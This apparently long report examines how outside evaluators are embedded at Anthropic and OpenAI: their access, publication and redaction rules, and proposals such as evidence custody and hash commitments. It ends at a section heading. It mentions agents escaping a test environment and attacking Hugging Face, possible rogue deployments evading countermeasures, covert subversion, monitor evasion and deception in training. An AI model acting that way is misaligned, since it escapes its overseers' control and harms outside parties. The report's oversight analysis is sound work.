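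Developers have a legitimate reason to restrict outside attackers, because a badly contained test can harm other people. In August 2026, after models in two outside tests had acted beyond the intended boundaries, OpenAI said it would review how it agrees on the scope of tests, handles requests for internet access or weaker safeguards, and sets the conditions for stopping. A bank's control team can similarly halt an attack that threatens customers. But a developer could also use safety limits to keep attackers away from a weak part of its system. A log of refused requests would at least show readers which parts the testers could not attack.

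## What access do evaluators working inside AI companies have?

Outside testers usually get access to an AI model for a few weeks and learn little about the company that built it. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to let some of them work inside. At Anthropic, six people from the nonprofit METR can see much of what the company's own risk assessors see. OpenAI has agreed narrower terms with four organisations, each of which will study a particular subject. Both companies give evaluators far more access than they had in 2023, but each company still decides how much to give.

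### METR's early tests

METR began inside the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group, and became a separate organisation at the end of 2023. It had published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude in March of that year. METR later said it had not audited either model, though some people took this work for an audit.

The METR team that tested GPT-4 worked under a non-disclosure agreement. It had no right or duty to tell outsiders what it found, and there was no formal expectation that the results would affect the release of the models. OpenAI let the team test several early versions of GPT-4, but it could not train the model further or try the final version, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving some problems. METR says it did not have the access it needed for a proper evaluation, and describes the work as an informal pilot or a research collaboration.

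For the next two years METR mostly tested individual models. It lists 15 such evaluations between March 2023 and September 2026, and carried out 12 of them in partnership with a developer. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, whose developers took no part.

Testing a model just before release comes late, because the developer's staff may already have been using it to write code and run experiments. In January 2025, METR argued that pre-release testing was not an adequate way to manage AI risk, since a model can be dangerous before any customer has it.

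By October 2025 METR was also checking a company's safety reasoning, in a review of Anthropic's report on the risk that its models would commit sabotage. According to METR (2025), Anthropic gave it the unredacted report, an internal team's draft critique of the report, written answers to questions and interviews with key employees. METR could therefore compare Anthropic's argument with evidence the public did not have, although Anthropic had still framed the case METR was reviewing.

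### Four companies in one assessment

METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a plan for regularly assessing whether the frontier AI industry as a whole might soon lose control of its systems. The first results appeared in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part.

METR asked whether AI agents (models that carry out tasks with little supervision) could start a "rogue deployment" inside these companies, meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning. The companies also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving.

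METR needed information about the company as well as the model, because an agent that could escape from a poorly monitored system might fail in a well monitored one. It concluded that the agents of February and March 2026 could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, but could not have made them highly resistant to the companies' countermeasures. METR assessed each company at a particular time, whether or not the company was about to release a model. It tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

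METR staff have also spent short periods at Anthropic and OpenAI testing the systems that monitor the companies' internal agents.

### The pledges of September 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit to investigate. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had two days on site at first and six by the end.

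In his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of advanced AI. The newsletter writer SE Gyges (2026) quotes the passage about evaluators in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* Amodei wanted every frontier AI company to give a team of embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would check whether the company followed its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of models (whether they pursue the goals their developer intends) and of the training that produces them. Anthropic committed to the plan without waiting for its competitors.

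On the same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that his company would do likewise, according to the AI newsletter thezvi. Later that month both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement in which AI companies promised to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. That promise does not require a company to give anyone the same level of access as an employee.

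"Employee-like" is a vague standard, because a recruiter and a research engineer at the same company can open very different files. In October, METR suggested a more useful comparison, in which its evaluators would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure, including training code, as an employee who studied similar questions. Amodei also described an ongoing arrangement in which evaluators would check the company's conduct as well as its models.

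The companies were meanwhile negotiating the details. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes their fear that evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors. One proposal was for company employees to watch the evaluators at work. Another would have barred an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Both would probably have made leaks less likely, but an observer would discourage staff from speaking frankly, and the ban would stretch a small supply of experts. On 14 October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and disclose any limits on access, according to Reuters.

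### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR the next day. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to close the gap between what evaluators understand about a company's systems and what the company understands. Six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as the company's risk assessment teams.

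Anthropic's staff may share information with METR's evaluators as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). An engineer can normally answer a question from METR unless the answer involves customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture (the design of its neural network).

Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic made the last exclusion because it fears leaks, as the evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share details of the architecture, after internal approval, when they really matter to an assessment. That is a sensible compromise, but the evaluators may not know when to ask. For example, if a new design let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, evaluators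 who rely on the written reasoning would need to know about the change.

METR has its own information barrier. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what the six are doing. The barrier protects Anthropic's secrets, but it also prevents the six from freely asking their colleagues for help.

Anthropic has set up three tiers of access for evaluators, and only METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access afterwards. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval. Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, is also an evaluator and has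 less access than METR.

METR staff had deep access to Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, when they studied how much AI was speeding up the company's own AI research. According to the German edition of their findings, *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, the evidence Anthropic shared included measurements from training, the computing power used in different areas, test results for internal models, forecasts for future ones and interviews. An evaluator with only the finished model could not have obtained most of this. Anthropic removed much of the evidence from the published version, so readers know far less than METR does. The work began a month before Amodei's pledge, so the October arrangement extended an already unusually close relationship.

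### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its agreements on 16 November and called them a first phase. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's list of what assessors may receive, which includes source code, training data, monitoring systems, technical documents and discussions with researchers. But each assessor gets only what OpenAI and the assessor agree its task requires. thezvi reproduces much of the detail:

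- Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, which Apollo calls subversion. Apollo will test four claims: that training did not encourage subversion, that demanding tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it. In the first stage Apollo can use selected models, relevant training data, test results and records of behaviour that OpenAI's monitors flagged.
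- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for good results.) METR can sample the model's attempts at tasks, saved copies of the model and OpenAI's monitoring records, and can set its own priorities within that run. The two organisations have provisionally agreed on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, but not on its scope.
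- Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests. A further assessment of about eight weeks should follow in early 2027, with broader access and information about how test results affect decisions to release a model.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models to help OpenAI monitor and debug its training runs. It will publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, so its role is closer to a technical contractor's than an evaluator's.

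OpenAI's rules on evaluators' contact with staff are stricter than Anthropic's. Apollo's team can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance, according to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report published by Boise State Public Radio. If anyone else approaches the team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property.

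| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 15 October 2026 | 16 November 2026 |
| People | Six | Six from Apollo, plus staff from the other three |
| Duration | Ongoing, under the September pledge | Four months for Apollo; six weeks for Transluce's first assessment |
| Scope | Risks, incidents and company practices | An agreed subject for each assessor |
| Systems and data | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams use | Selected models, records and test results, depending on the subject |
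| Conversations with staff | As with a colleague in alignment risk | For Apollo, approved employees; others only after OpenAI is involved |
| Main exclusions | Customer data, legally privileged material and usually model architecture | Internal Slack messages, and whatever OpenAI withholds under the agreements |

### Do OpenAI's terms meet Altman's pledge?

Many AI safety researchers think evaluators working inside AI companies do not have enough access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the four assessors at OpenAI have very narrow scopes and that only two of them seem able to talk to employees. She also objected that none of them can read Slack, where OpenAI's staff discuss their work. Staff can prepare their answers for an interview, but old messages can show what they thought before they knew an outsider would read them.

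thezvi makes a more basic criticism, that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. In Amodei's proposal this was the evaluators' first task. Mother Jones also objects that OpenAI can, in many cases, approve each member of an assessor's team. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, which gives it a reason to be unfriendly, but its account of the terms largely agrees with NPR's. OpenAI itself conceded in a footnote that its first METR assessment is less extensive than the one METR had proposed.

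OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and can ask OpenAI to confirm things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said the assessors would have deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI also says its rules balance access against security and confidentiality.

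The security concern is legitimate. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information, but an evaluator holding unreleased models from several companies would be an attractive target.

OpenAI's reasons are a better argument for starting cautiously than for calling the result employee-like access. Anthropic faced the same lack of standards, yet it gave METR a broad role and let Anthropic staff talk to METR by default. OpenAI's assessors have temporary access to selected material for agreed projects, which is closer to what a consultant gets. The projects may still be valuable. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate whom thezvi cites, criticised METR's assignment as extremely narrow but considered the four projects reasonable collaborations if they lead to broader ones.

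### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Several weeks before OpenAI announced the agreements, it dismissed three employees who worked on safety. A spokesperson told CNBC (2026) that the three had broken company policies on accessing and handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed OpenAI had dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak had been the company's technical contact for two evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack.

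Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. OpenAI disputed his account and said it was committed to embedding outside assessors and was finalising contracts with them.

The public evidence does not establish why the three lost their jobs. The two explanations could describe the same events, since an employee who tells an evaluator more than company policy allows has both helped the evaluator and broken the policy. Both sides also have an interest in how people see the dismissals. Whichever account is right, the dismissals could make other employees more careful. An engineer who is unsure what the policy allows can protect herself by telling an evaluator only what a manager has cleared.

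Such caution could make even generous access much less useful. Suppose a training team found signs of deception, changed the reward and wrote two paragraphs about it in a long technical log. An evaluator with access to the log might take months to find those paragraphs, but an engineer who remembered the episode could point her to them in a minute. As Von Arx told NPR, employees help evaluators find their blind spots.

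OpenAI's approved list makes this kind of help less likely. An employee who isn't on the list can't discuss anything substantive with Apollo until OpenAI knows about it. That may be harmless if she wants to explain how a database works, but she may well stay silent if her concern is about her own manager. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to METR, which is better than requiring approval. But the company could withdraw that encouragement, whereas Boeing's delegated staff have a legal right to speak to their regulator.

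All three former employees regard the November terms as a retreat from Altman's pledge. Balesni says that in his last week he saw outside evaluators negotiating for small improvements in access. He says he asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised it, and that nobody had a good answer.

### How much can six people examine?

METR has fewer than 50 full-time employees, according to CNBC, while the leading AI companies employ thousands. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He says they will receive as many documents as an employee does and will spend most of their time keeping up. He still prefers the arrangement to having none, and another security specialist in the same article called it the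 best news he had seen all week.

The Hugging Face investigation supports Krell's concern. The three investigators had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. According to Mother Jones, one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Evaluators can read more by using AI agents, but they then have to check the agents' work, and the agents may share blind spots with the model under investigation.

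Simple sampling also has limits. Suppose evaluators read 3,000 records chosen at random from a training run that produced 10 million, and find no serious misbehaviour. A standard rule of thumb puts the upper limit on the true rate, with 95 percent confidence, at about

3 / 3,000 = 0.1 percent

Even 0.1 percent of 10 million records is 10,000 records. Evaluators can do better by searching where they expect trouble, which requires understanding the training run and talking to the people who ran it.

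A small team can still answer a well-chosen question. Two resident inspectors do not examine every valve in a nuclear plant. Six people with four months could probably learn a good deal about Apollo's four claims, but they might spread themselves too thinly if asked to watch over Anthropic in general. The broader assignment needs either more people or a published account of what the team had no time to examine.

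### Who sets the scope and who can end the access?

Limiting an evaluation to a narrow question does more harm when the developer chooses the question. OpenAI chose its largest reinforcement learning run for METR to examine, which is reasonable because a very large run is an obvious place to look for new misbehaviour. But METR cannot follow up what it finds there by investigating other runs unless OpenAI agrees. If a worrying behaviour first appeared in a smaller experiment, METR might see it and never learn where it came from. At Anthropic, METR can report on risks, incidents and the company's practices, so it has more freedom to pursue what it finds.

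Both companies gave this access voluntarily. SE Gyges argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic, partly because the company could revoke any authority METR has. This fairly describes METR's formal position. Until it approved the use of its non-public information, each of the four companies in the Frontier Risk Report exercise could withdraw without the public finding out. METR says it offered this option because its work relies on strong relationships with companies, and acknowledges that concern for these relationships also affected some of its smaller decisions.

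METR has criticized Anthropic even though the company can revoke its access. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the automated research part of an Anthropic risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought, for example, that a survey Anthropic relied on had too few respondents and badly framed questions. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access. This is only one case, and METR was criticizing the quality of an argument, which is an easier test than a finding that might delay a profitable model would be.

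Public pledges have probably made it harder for companies to expel evaluators. If Anthropic removed the six METR employees now, it would have to explain why, and people would suspect that the employees had found something. OpenAI has less need to expel anyone, because it can let a four-month or six-week project end and not offer another. An assessor that hopes for a second contract has a reason to avoid causing trouble during the first. A minimum term would reduce this pressure, particularly if it ran past the next major release and the evaluator could announce when and why access ended.

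## Who keeps the evidence and decides what is published?

An evaluator can have wide access and complete freedom to reach her own conclusions, and still be unable to tell anyone what she found. Suppose she concludes that an AI company's monitoring misses a dangerous kind of behaviour. If the company can block her report, the public doesn't find out. If it can only remove parts, it may keep her conclusion but cut the logs that support it, so readers have to take her word for it. And if the only copy of the logs is on the company's computers, nobody can check later whether she read them correctly or whether the company gave her all of them.

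### Four rules for publication

Agreements between AI companies and evaluators follow roughly four rules:

- The builder must approve the report before the evaluator publishes it.
- The builder cannot stop the report but may redact (remove) information in agreed categories, such as customer data.
- The builder may redact, and the evaluator may object in public without revealing what is missing.
- The builder has no control over the report.

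METR worked under the first rule in 2025, when it reviewed OpenAI's tests of whether criminals could retrain the gpt-oss models to be dangerous. A non-disclosure agreement required METR to submit its post about the review to OpenAI for review and approval. METR says its conclusions did not change, but OpenAI asked for one material edit. METR had recommended that OpenAI set out clear criteria for classing a model as highly capable. Its discussion of OpenAI's response mentioned differences between an early draft of OpenAI's paper and the published version. OpenAI considered the draft confidential, so METR removed the reference.

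The edit concerned the only one of METR's six most urgent recommendations that OpenAI had not fully carried out. Readers know about the edit because METR described it in a footnote, but OpenAI also had the right to approve the footnote.

For its Frontier Risk Report, METR wrote a private report for each of the four companies that took part. Each company then chose which of its non-public evidence METR could disclose, but had no editorial control over the public report, according to METR's summary in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. This is close to the second rule, although a company that approves each item has more power than one that must point to an agreed category. METR also told readers that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise. Without that statement, readers couldn't tell whether a redaction was trivial or crucial.

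Anthropic requires approval only for reports by evaluators in the lowest of its three tiers. Evaluators in the upper two may publicly challenge its redactions, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic says it cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices. The right to object makes redaction less attractive to the company, because readers of an objection learn that someone who has seen the missing passage thinks they should see it too, although they still can't judge who is right.

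OpenAI's terms for Apollo Research are similar. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. thezvi quotes Apollo as saying that it can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. The ban on removing unfavourable findings may be hard to enforce, because an embarrassing finding about a training method will usually contain confidential details of the method. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

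METR did not need permission to publish its evaluations of DeepSeek and Qwen models, but it also had no inside access. Evaluators without legal powers usually have complete freedom to publish only if they work without the company's help.

### OpenAI's attestation rule

Apollo's agreement has a separate rule for discussions with OpenAI's employees. Apollo can publish information based on these discussions only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

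Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team switched off a monitor for a week in August. Apollo asks OpenAI to attest to this. If OpenAI agrees, Apollo can publish. If it declines, Apollo can look for a gap in the monitoring records and publish what it finds. If the records are missing or unclear, the engineer's account stays out of the report, and readers learn only that OpenAI declined an attestation.

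The attestation rule lets OpenAI decide whether uncorroborated testimony against it can be published at all. Its purpose is sensible, since employees misremember things and a company should have a chance to correct mistakes before they appear in public. But an ordinary right of reply would also provide that chance, by letting Apollo publish the engineer's account alongside OpenAI's denial. Apollo also reveals what somebody has said when it requests attestation, and if the list of approved employees is short, OpenAI may easily guess who said it.

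### The negotiations of October 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive wrote that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that as recently as 5 October both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed, and a week later the company announced its three tiers.

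Anthropic replied that the description did not fit all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had previously worked with controlled their own methods, criteria, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

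These replies are consistent with much of what the anonymous sources described. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval rights over some evaluators, and OpenAI's denial covered only the full text. Reuters had also seen an existing contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, had signed a letter by evaluators calling for independent control of findings and protection from retaliation.

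A company can also influence a report without using any contractual right. OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report that METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, wrote about the Hugging Face attack. The two groups also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They said that, apart from the redactions, nothing important to their conclusions was missing. But they acknowledged that their worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. A right to publish does not remove that worry, but disclosing it helps readers allow for it.

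### What readers could check in METR's November review

On 5 November METR published the results of its 11 weeks of work on automated research at Anthropic. It concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very unsure of this figure and would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

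Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, which is much broader than a right to redact only listed categories. METR could publish its overall conclusions freely. It could also disclose whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted information. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, according to thezvi, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

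| METR's conclusion | What readers could see | What they could not check |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 | The 95 percent interval (1.5 to 2.8), and the reason the figure exceeds the 1.7 that Anthropic had published: METR included unreleased models | The scores of the unreleased models, since outsiders cannot test them |
| AI use probably caused most of the speedup | Informal polls in which staff reported being about 12 times as productive, which METR considered very weak evidence | Internal data on exactly what was driving the speedup |
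| No significant bottleneck seemed likely to stop progress in the next 12 months | METR's warning that its view had changed several times and that it was not confident | The analysis of the possible bottlenecks |

The figures in the first two rows come partly from Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

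The redactions weakened the conclusion about bottlenecks the most. That conclusion bears directly on whether progress could become dangerously fast, and METR was unsure of it. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert with the same data might have disagreed. It acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

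Even the unredacted report would have been incomplete. In a few cases, Anthropic considered relevant information too sensitive to show METR, and the roughly 15 staff interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics.

On the same day, METR published a shorter review of the automated research section in Anthropic's August risk report. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR had read the public and private versions and judged that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". One of the most useful things an evaluator can do with evidence she may not publish is to tell readers in which direction the public version misleads them, even if she can't say by how much.

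Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would make the danger worse. The second reason is serious, because METR was measuring the speedup that others might copy. But it supports the same redactions as Anthropic's commercial interest, and the company was planning to sell shares to the public later that month. It is also a much weaker reason for withholding the details from a regulator or legislature that can keep a secret than from competitors. thezvi suggests that Congress should subpoena the full report.

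### What developers and evaluators need to keep secret

Developers usually want to protect customer data, security information and trade secrets. Customers' names and messages seldom matter to a safety finding, so readers lose little when they are removed. A description of how an agent evaded a monitor matters more, but the developer can often repair the monitor and then let the evaluator publish. Trade secrets cause the most trouble. A person with knowledge of past dealings with the companies told Reuters that information the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk.

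Developers will also share less with a careless evaluator. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". Only the researchers evaluating a model can see its answers. METR also warns staff about less obvious leaks, such as calendar event names on a meeting-room display, and keeps a log of slips and near misses.

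These precautions limit what the public learns. Under METR's policy, staff should base comments about AI companies only on public information and, outside official communications, avoid sweeping statements about what a company can do. This is reasonable, because an offhand comparison could reveal a test result. But it means some of the best-informed outsiders can say little between reports, which makes the terms for the reports even more important.

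Technology may eventually reduce the conflict. *Position* (2025), a paper on outside evaluation of proprietary AI systems, argues that builders and evaluators both need privacy and explores providing it through cryptography and special hardware. For example, a secure computer could run an evaluator's secret test on a builder's secret model and release only the score. This would help much more with fixed tests than with investigations where the evaluator must read documents and follow up on what she finds.

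### Registering a trial before the results are known

A builder that controls publication can also hide that a study took place. Medicine had this problem for decades. If a drug company ran five trials and published the two that favoured its drug, doctors had no easy way to learn about the other three.

Trial registration deals with this by creating a public record before anyone knows the results. The researchers describe the treatment, the number of patients and the main measure of success, and the registry keeps dated copies of later changes. In 2005 a group of leading medical journals began refusing to publish trials that had not been registered before the first patient enrolled. Since 2007, US law has required many trials of drugs and medical devices to be registered and their results to be posted on a government website, usually within a year of completion.

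Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined large trials funded by the US government's heart institute. Before 2000, when registration was not required, 17 of 30 trials reported a significant benefit on their main measure, compared with 2 of 25 after 2000. Other things also changed, including the standard of ordinary treatment, so registration may explain only part of the difference. But it stopped researchers from choosing the main measure after seeing the data, which had been an easy way to get a favourable result.

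Registration doesn't force anyone to publish. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) found that only 41 percent of the 4,209 trials then due to report under the US law had done so on time. They could calculate this figure only because the registry also listed the trials that hadn't reported.

An AI evaluator could similarly register the model version, the question, the pass mark and the planned completion date before starting work. The registration has to be public, or at least visible to someone outside the company. When METR asked OpenAI about its criteria in the gpt-oss review, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biological and chemical risks. It did not share the thresholds, why it chose them or how it registered them, so METR could not check whether OpenAI had kept to them. METR suggested that developers could at least show their thresholds to the public or outside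 reviewers before each evaluation.

### Who holds the flight recorder

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US federal agency, protects evidence from serious air accidents by taking custody of it. The airline must preserve the wreckage, flight recorders and relevant records until the NTSB does so. The agency reads the recorders in its own laboratory.

The NTSB can still make the manufacturer a "party" to the investigation, and the manufacturer's engineers then work alongside the agency's staff to examine the wreckage and explain the aircraft's systems. The manufacturer cannot send lawyers or insurers as its representatives. It may submit its own proposed findings, but the NTSB does the analysis and its board members decide the probable cause.

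Custody of the evidence also gives investigators leverage. In January 2024 a panel blew off a Boeing 737 MAX in flight. That June, Boeing gave reporters non-public information about the investigation. The NTSB kept Boeing as a party to it but cut off the company's access to the information investigators produced. An evaluator who works from a company's files on that company's computer can't restrict the company's access in this way, because the company controls hers.

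In the Hugging Face investigation, the investigators received a more complete set of the agents' transcripts only on their third and last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. OpenAI may simply have had trouble collecting the files, but the investigators could only ask about the gaps they noticed.

AI companies could adopt part of the NTSB's system before an accident happens. They could continuously send copies of agents' logs to an outside organisation, encrypted to keep customers' data and trade secrets hidden from it. After an incident, investigators would receive the key through an agreed procedure. The company's engineers would still help to interpret the logs, but they could not alter or delete the outside copy.

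Custody can protect only records that exist. In the 737 MAX case, the cockpit voice recorder kept just two hours of sound and had recorded over the accident before anyone stopped it. Boeing could not find documents for the factory work when its staff removed the panel. An AI company that keeps agents' logs for a week would leave investigators with the same problem, so an agreement on custody also needs to specify what the company records and how long it keeps those records.

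### Sealing a finding with a hash

An evaluator sometimes needs to keep a conclusion private and later prove that she had reached it by a certain date. A colleague could keep a sealed copy, but readers would have to trust the colleague. A cryptographic commitment removes most of that need for trust.

It uses a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint. The widely used SHA-256 produces a 64-character fingerprint. Changing one comma in the text changes the fingerprint completely, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same fingerprint.

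Suppose the finding is "The model gave a false report in 6 of 300 tasks". The evaluator proceeds as follows:

1. She generates a long random string, *r*, and keeps it secret.
2. She joins *r* to the finding and computes *h* = SHA-256(*r* + finding), where the plus sign means placing one text after the other.
3. She publishes *h* somewhere that records the date and that neither she nor the builder can alter.
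4. When she is free to publish, she reveals the finding and *r*. Anyone can repeat the calculation and check that the result is *h*.

The random string prevents guessing. Without it, a reader could hash the sentence with every number from 0 to 300 and see which of the 301 versions matched, all in less than a second. If *r* has 128 random bits, there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible strings for each version. A computer that tried a billion billion a second would need about ten trillion years to try them all for one version.

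When the fingerprints match, readers know that the evaluator has not changed the text since she published *h*. They cannot tell from a match whether the finding is true or whether she saw all the evidence. She could also publish one fingerprint for "safe" and another for "unsafe", then reveal only the text that turned out to be right. To prevent this, she should register a single commitment for each stage of an evaluation and account for any that she never opens.

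The same method works for evidence. If a builder hands over 300 log files, the evaluator can publish a separate fingerprint for each file, each made with its own random string. She can later show readers ten files and keep the other 290 secret, and readers can confirm that the ten are unchanged. The fingerprints can't reveal whether the builder held back other files.

A commitment does not give anyone the right to publish the finding. If the contract bars the evaluator from ever revealing it, she can show only a 64-character fingerprint. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the text, so a builder has no good confidentiality reason to object to its publication. METR could, for instance, publish the fingerprint of its 100-page report on Anthropic. If Congress later obtained the report, it could check that the text had not changed since METR made the fingerprint.

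### How to settle disputes over redactions

A redaction log lists everything the builder has removed, with a reason for each item. Anthropic did something similar in its sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6, explaining the five redactions in footnotes. METR (2026) saw the missing text and said whether it thought each redaction was justified and correctly labelled. In an earlier review, METR (2025) judged Anthropic's redactions justified on balance.

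A fuller log would also tell readers which findings depend on the missing text. For an imaginary report, it might look like this:

| Missing text | Builder's reason | Findings affected | Evaluator's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names of two customers | Customer data | None | Agrees |
| How an agent evaded a monitor | Security | Finding 3 | Agrees for 90 days, while the builder repairs the monitor |
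| Rate of deception during training | Trade secret | Finding 1 | Disagrees; "between 1 and 5 percent" would reveal little |

A builder can avoid the log by never putting evidence in the document. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February 2026 report, notes that Anthropic relied on non-public evidence and that METR did not assess whether leaving it out was justified. The log should therefore also cover evidence that the evaluator asked for and did not receive.

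For the items still in dispute, the two sides could appoint a neutral reviewer to read the missing text in private and decide. American judges sometimes do this with documents that one side in a lawsuit wants to withhold. The reviewer would need to understand AI research and not work for the builder, the evaluator or a competitor, and few people meet both conditions.

Anthropic gave one of its own models, Mythos 5, access to internal documents, Slack channels and code, and asked it whether a draft of the August risk report had omitted or over-redacted anything. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the review took 24 minutes and began with a warning about the model's own conflict of interest. A check like this can catch careless omissions quickly. But it can't settle a dispute between Anthropic and an outsider, because Anthropic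 trained the reviewer and chose the question.

The builder's review of a report needs a deadline, because a builder can block publication by delaying its review. Contracts between universities and drug companies commonly give the sponsor 30 to 60 days to look for confidential information, after which the researchers may publish. AI evaluators probably need a shorter period, since the next model could be on sale within two months. The contract should also let the evaluator publish if the builder doesn't respond by the deadline. METR's October proposal asked developers to allow timely publication.

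Evaluators should record disagreement among themselves as well as with the builder. Members of the NTSB can attach dissenting statements to an accident report. METR disclosed in its November review that its team still disagreed about the evidence. In May it published both the original and the updated version of its review of Anthropic's February report, with a list of the differences. Readers could see which criticisms METR had changed after Anthropic agreed to revise the report. An evaluator who thinks her colleagues conceded too easily should be able to add a signed note, subject to the same redaction rules as the rest of the report.

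## Who may choose and pay the evaluators of AI companies?

An evaluator's right to publish unfavorable findings matters less if the company can choose an evaluator who is unlikely to find problems. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. Some take no money from the companies they examine, while others do a lot of business with them. Existing rules mostly let companies decide how to choose and pay evaluators, but legislators, researchers and evaluators have proposed stricter rules.

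Developers still do most evaluations themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards (the documents developers publish about a model's abilities and risks) to the organisations that ran them and those organisations' funders, and found that developers had run 68 percent. The same few outside evaluators appeared in several developers' cards, and some of them had funding from developers whose models they were helping to evaluate. The paper counts only the funding ties that evaluators and funders disclose, so there may be more.

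### Shares, jobs and takeover offers

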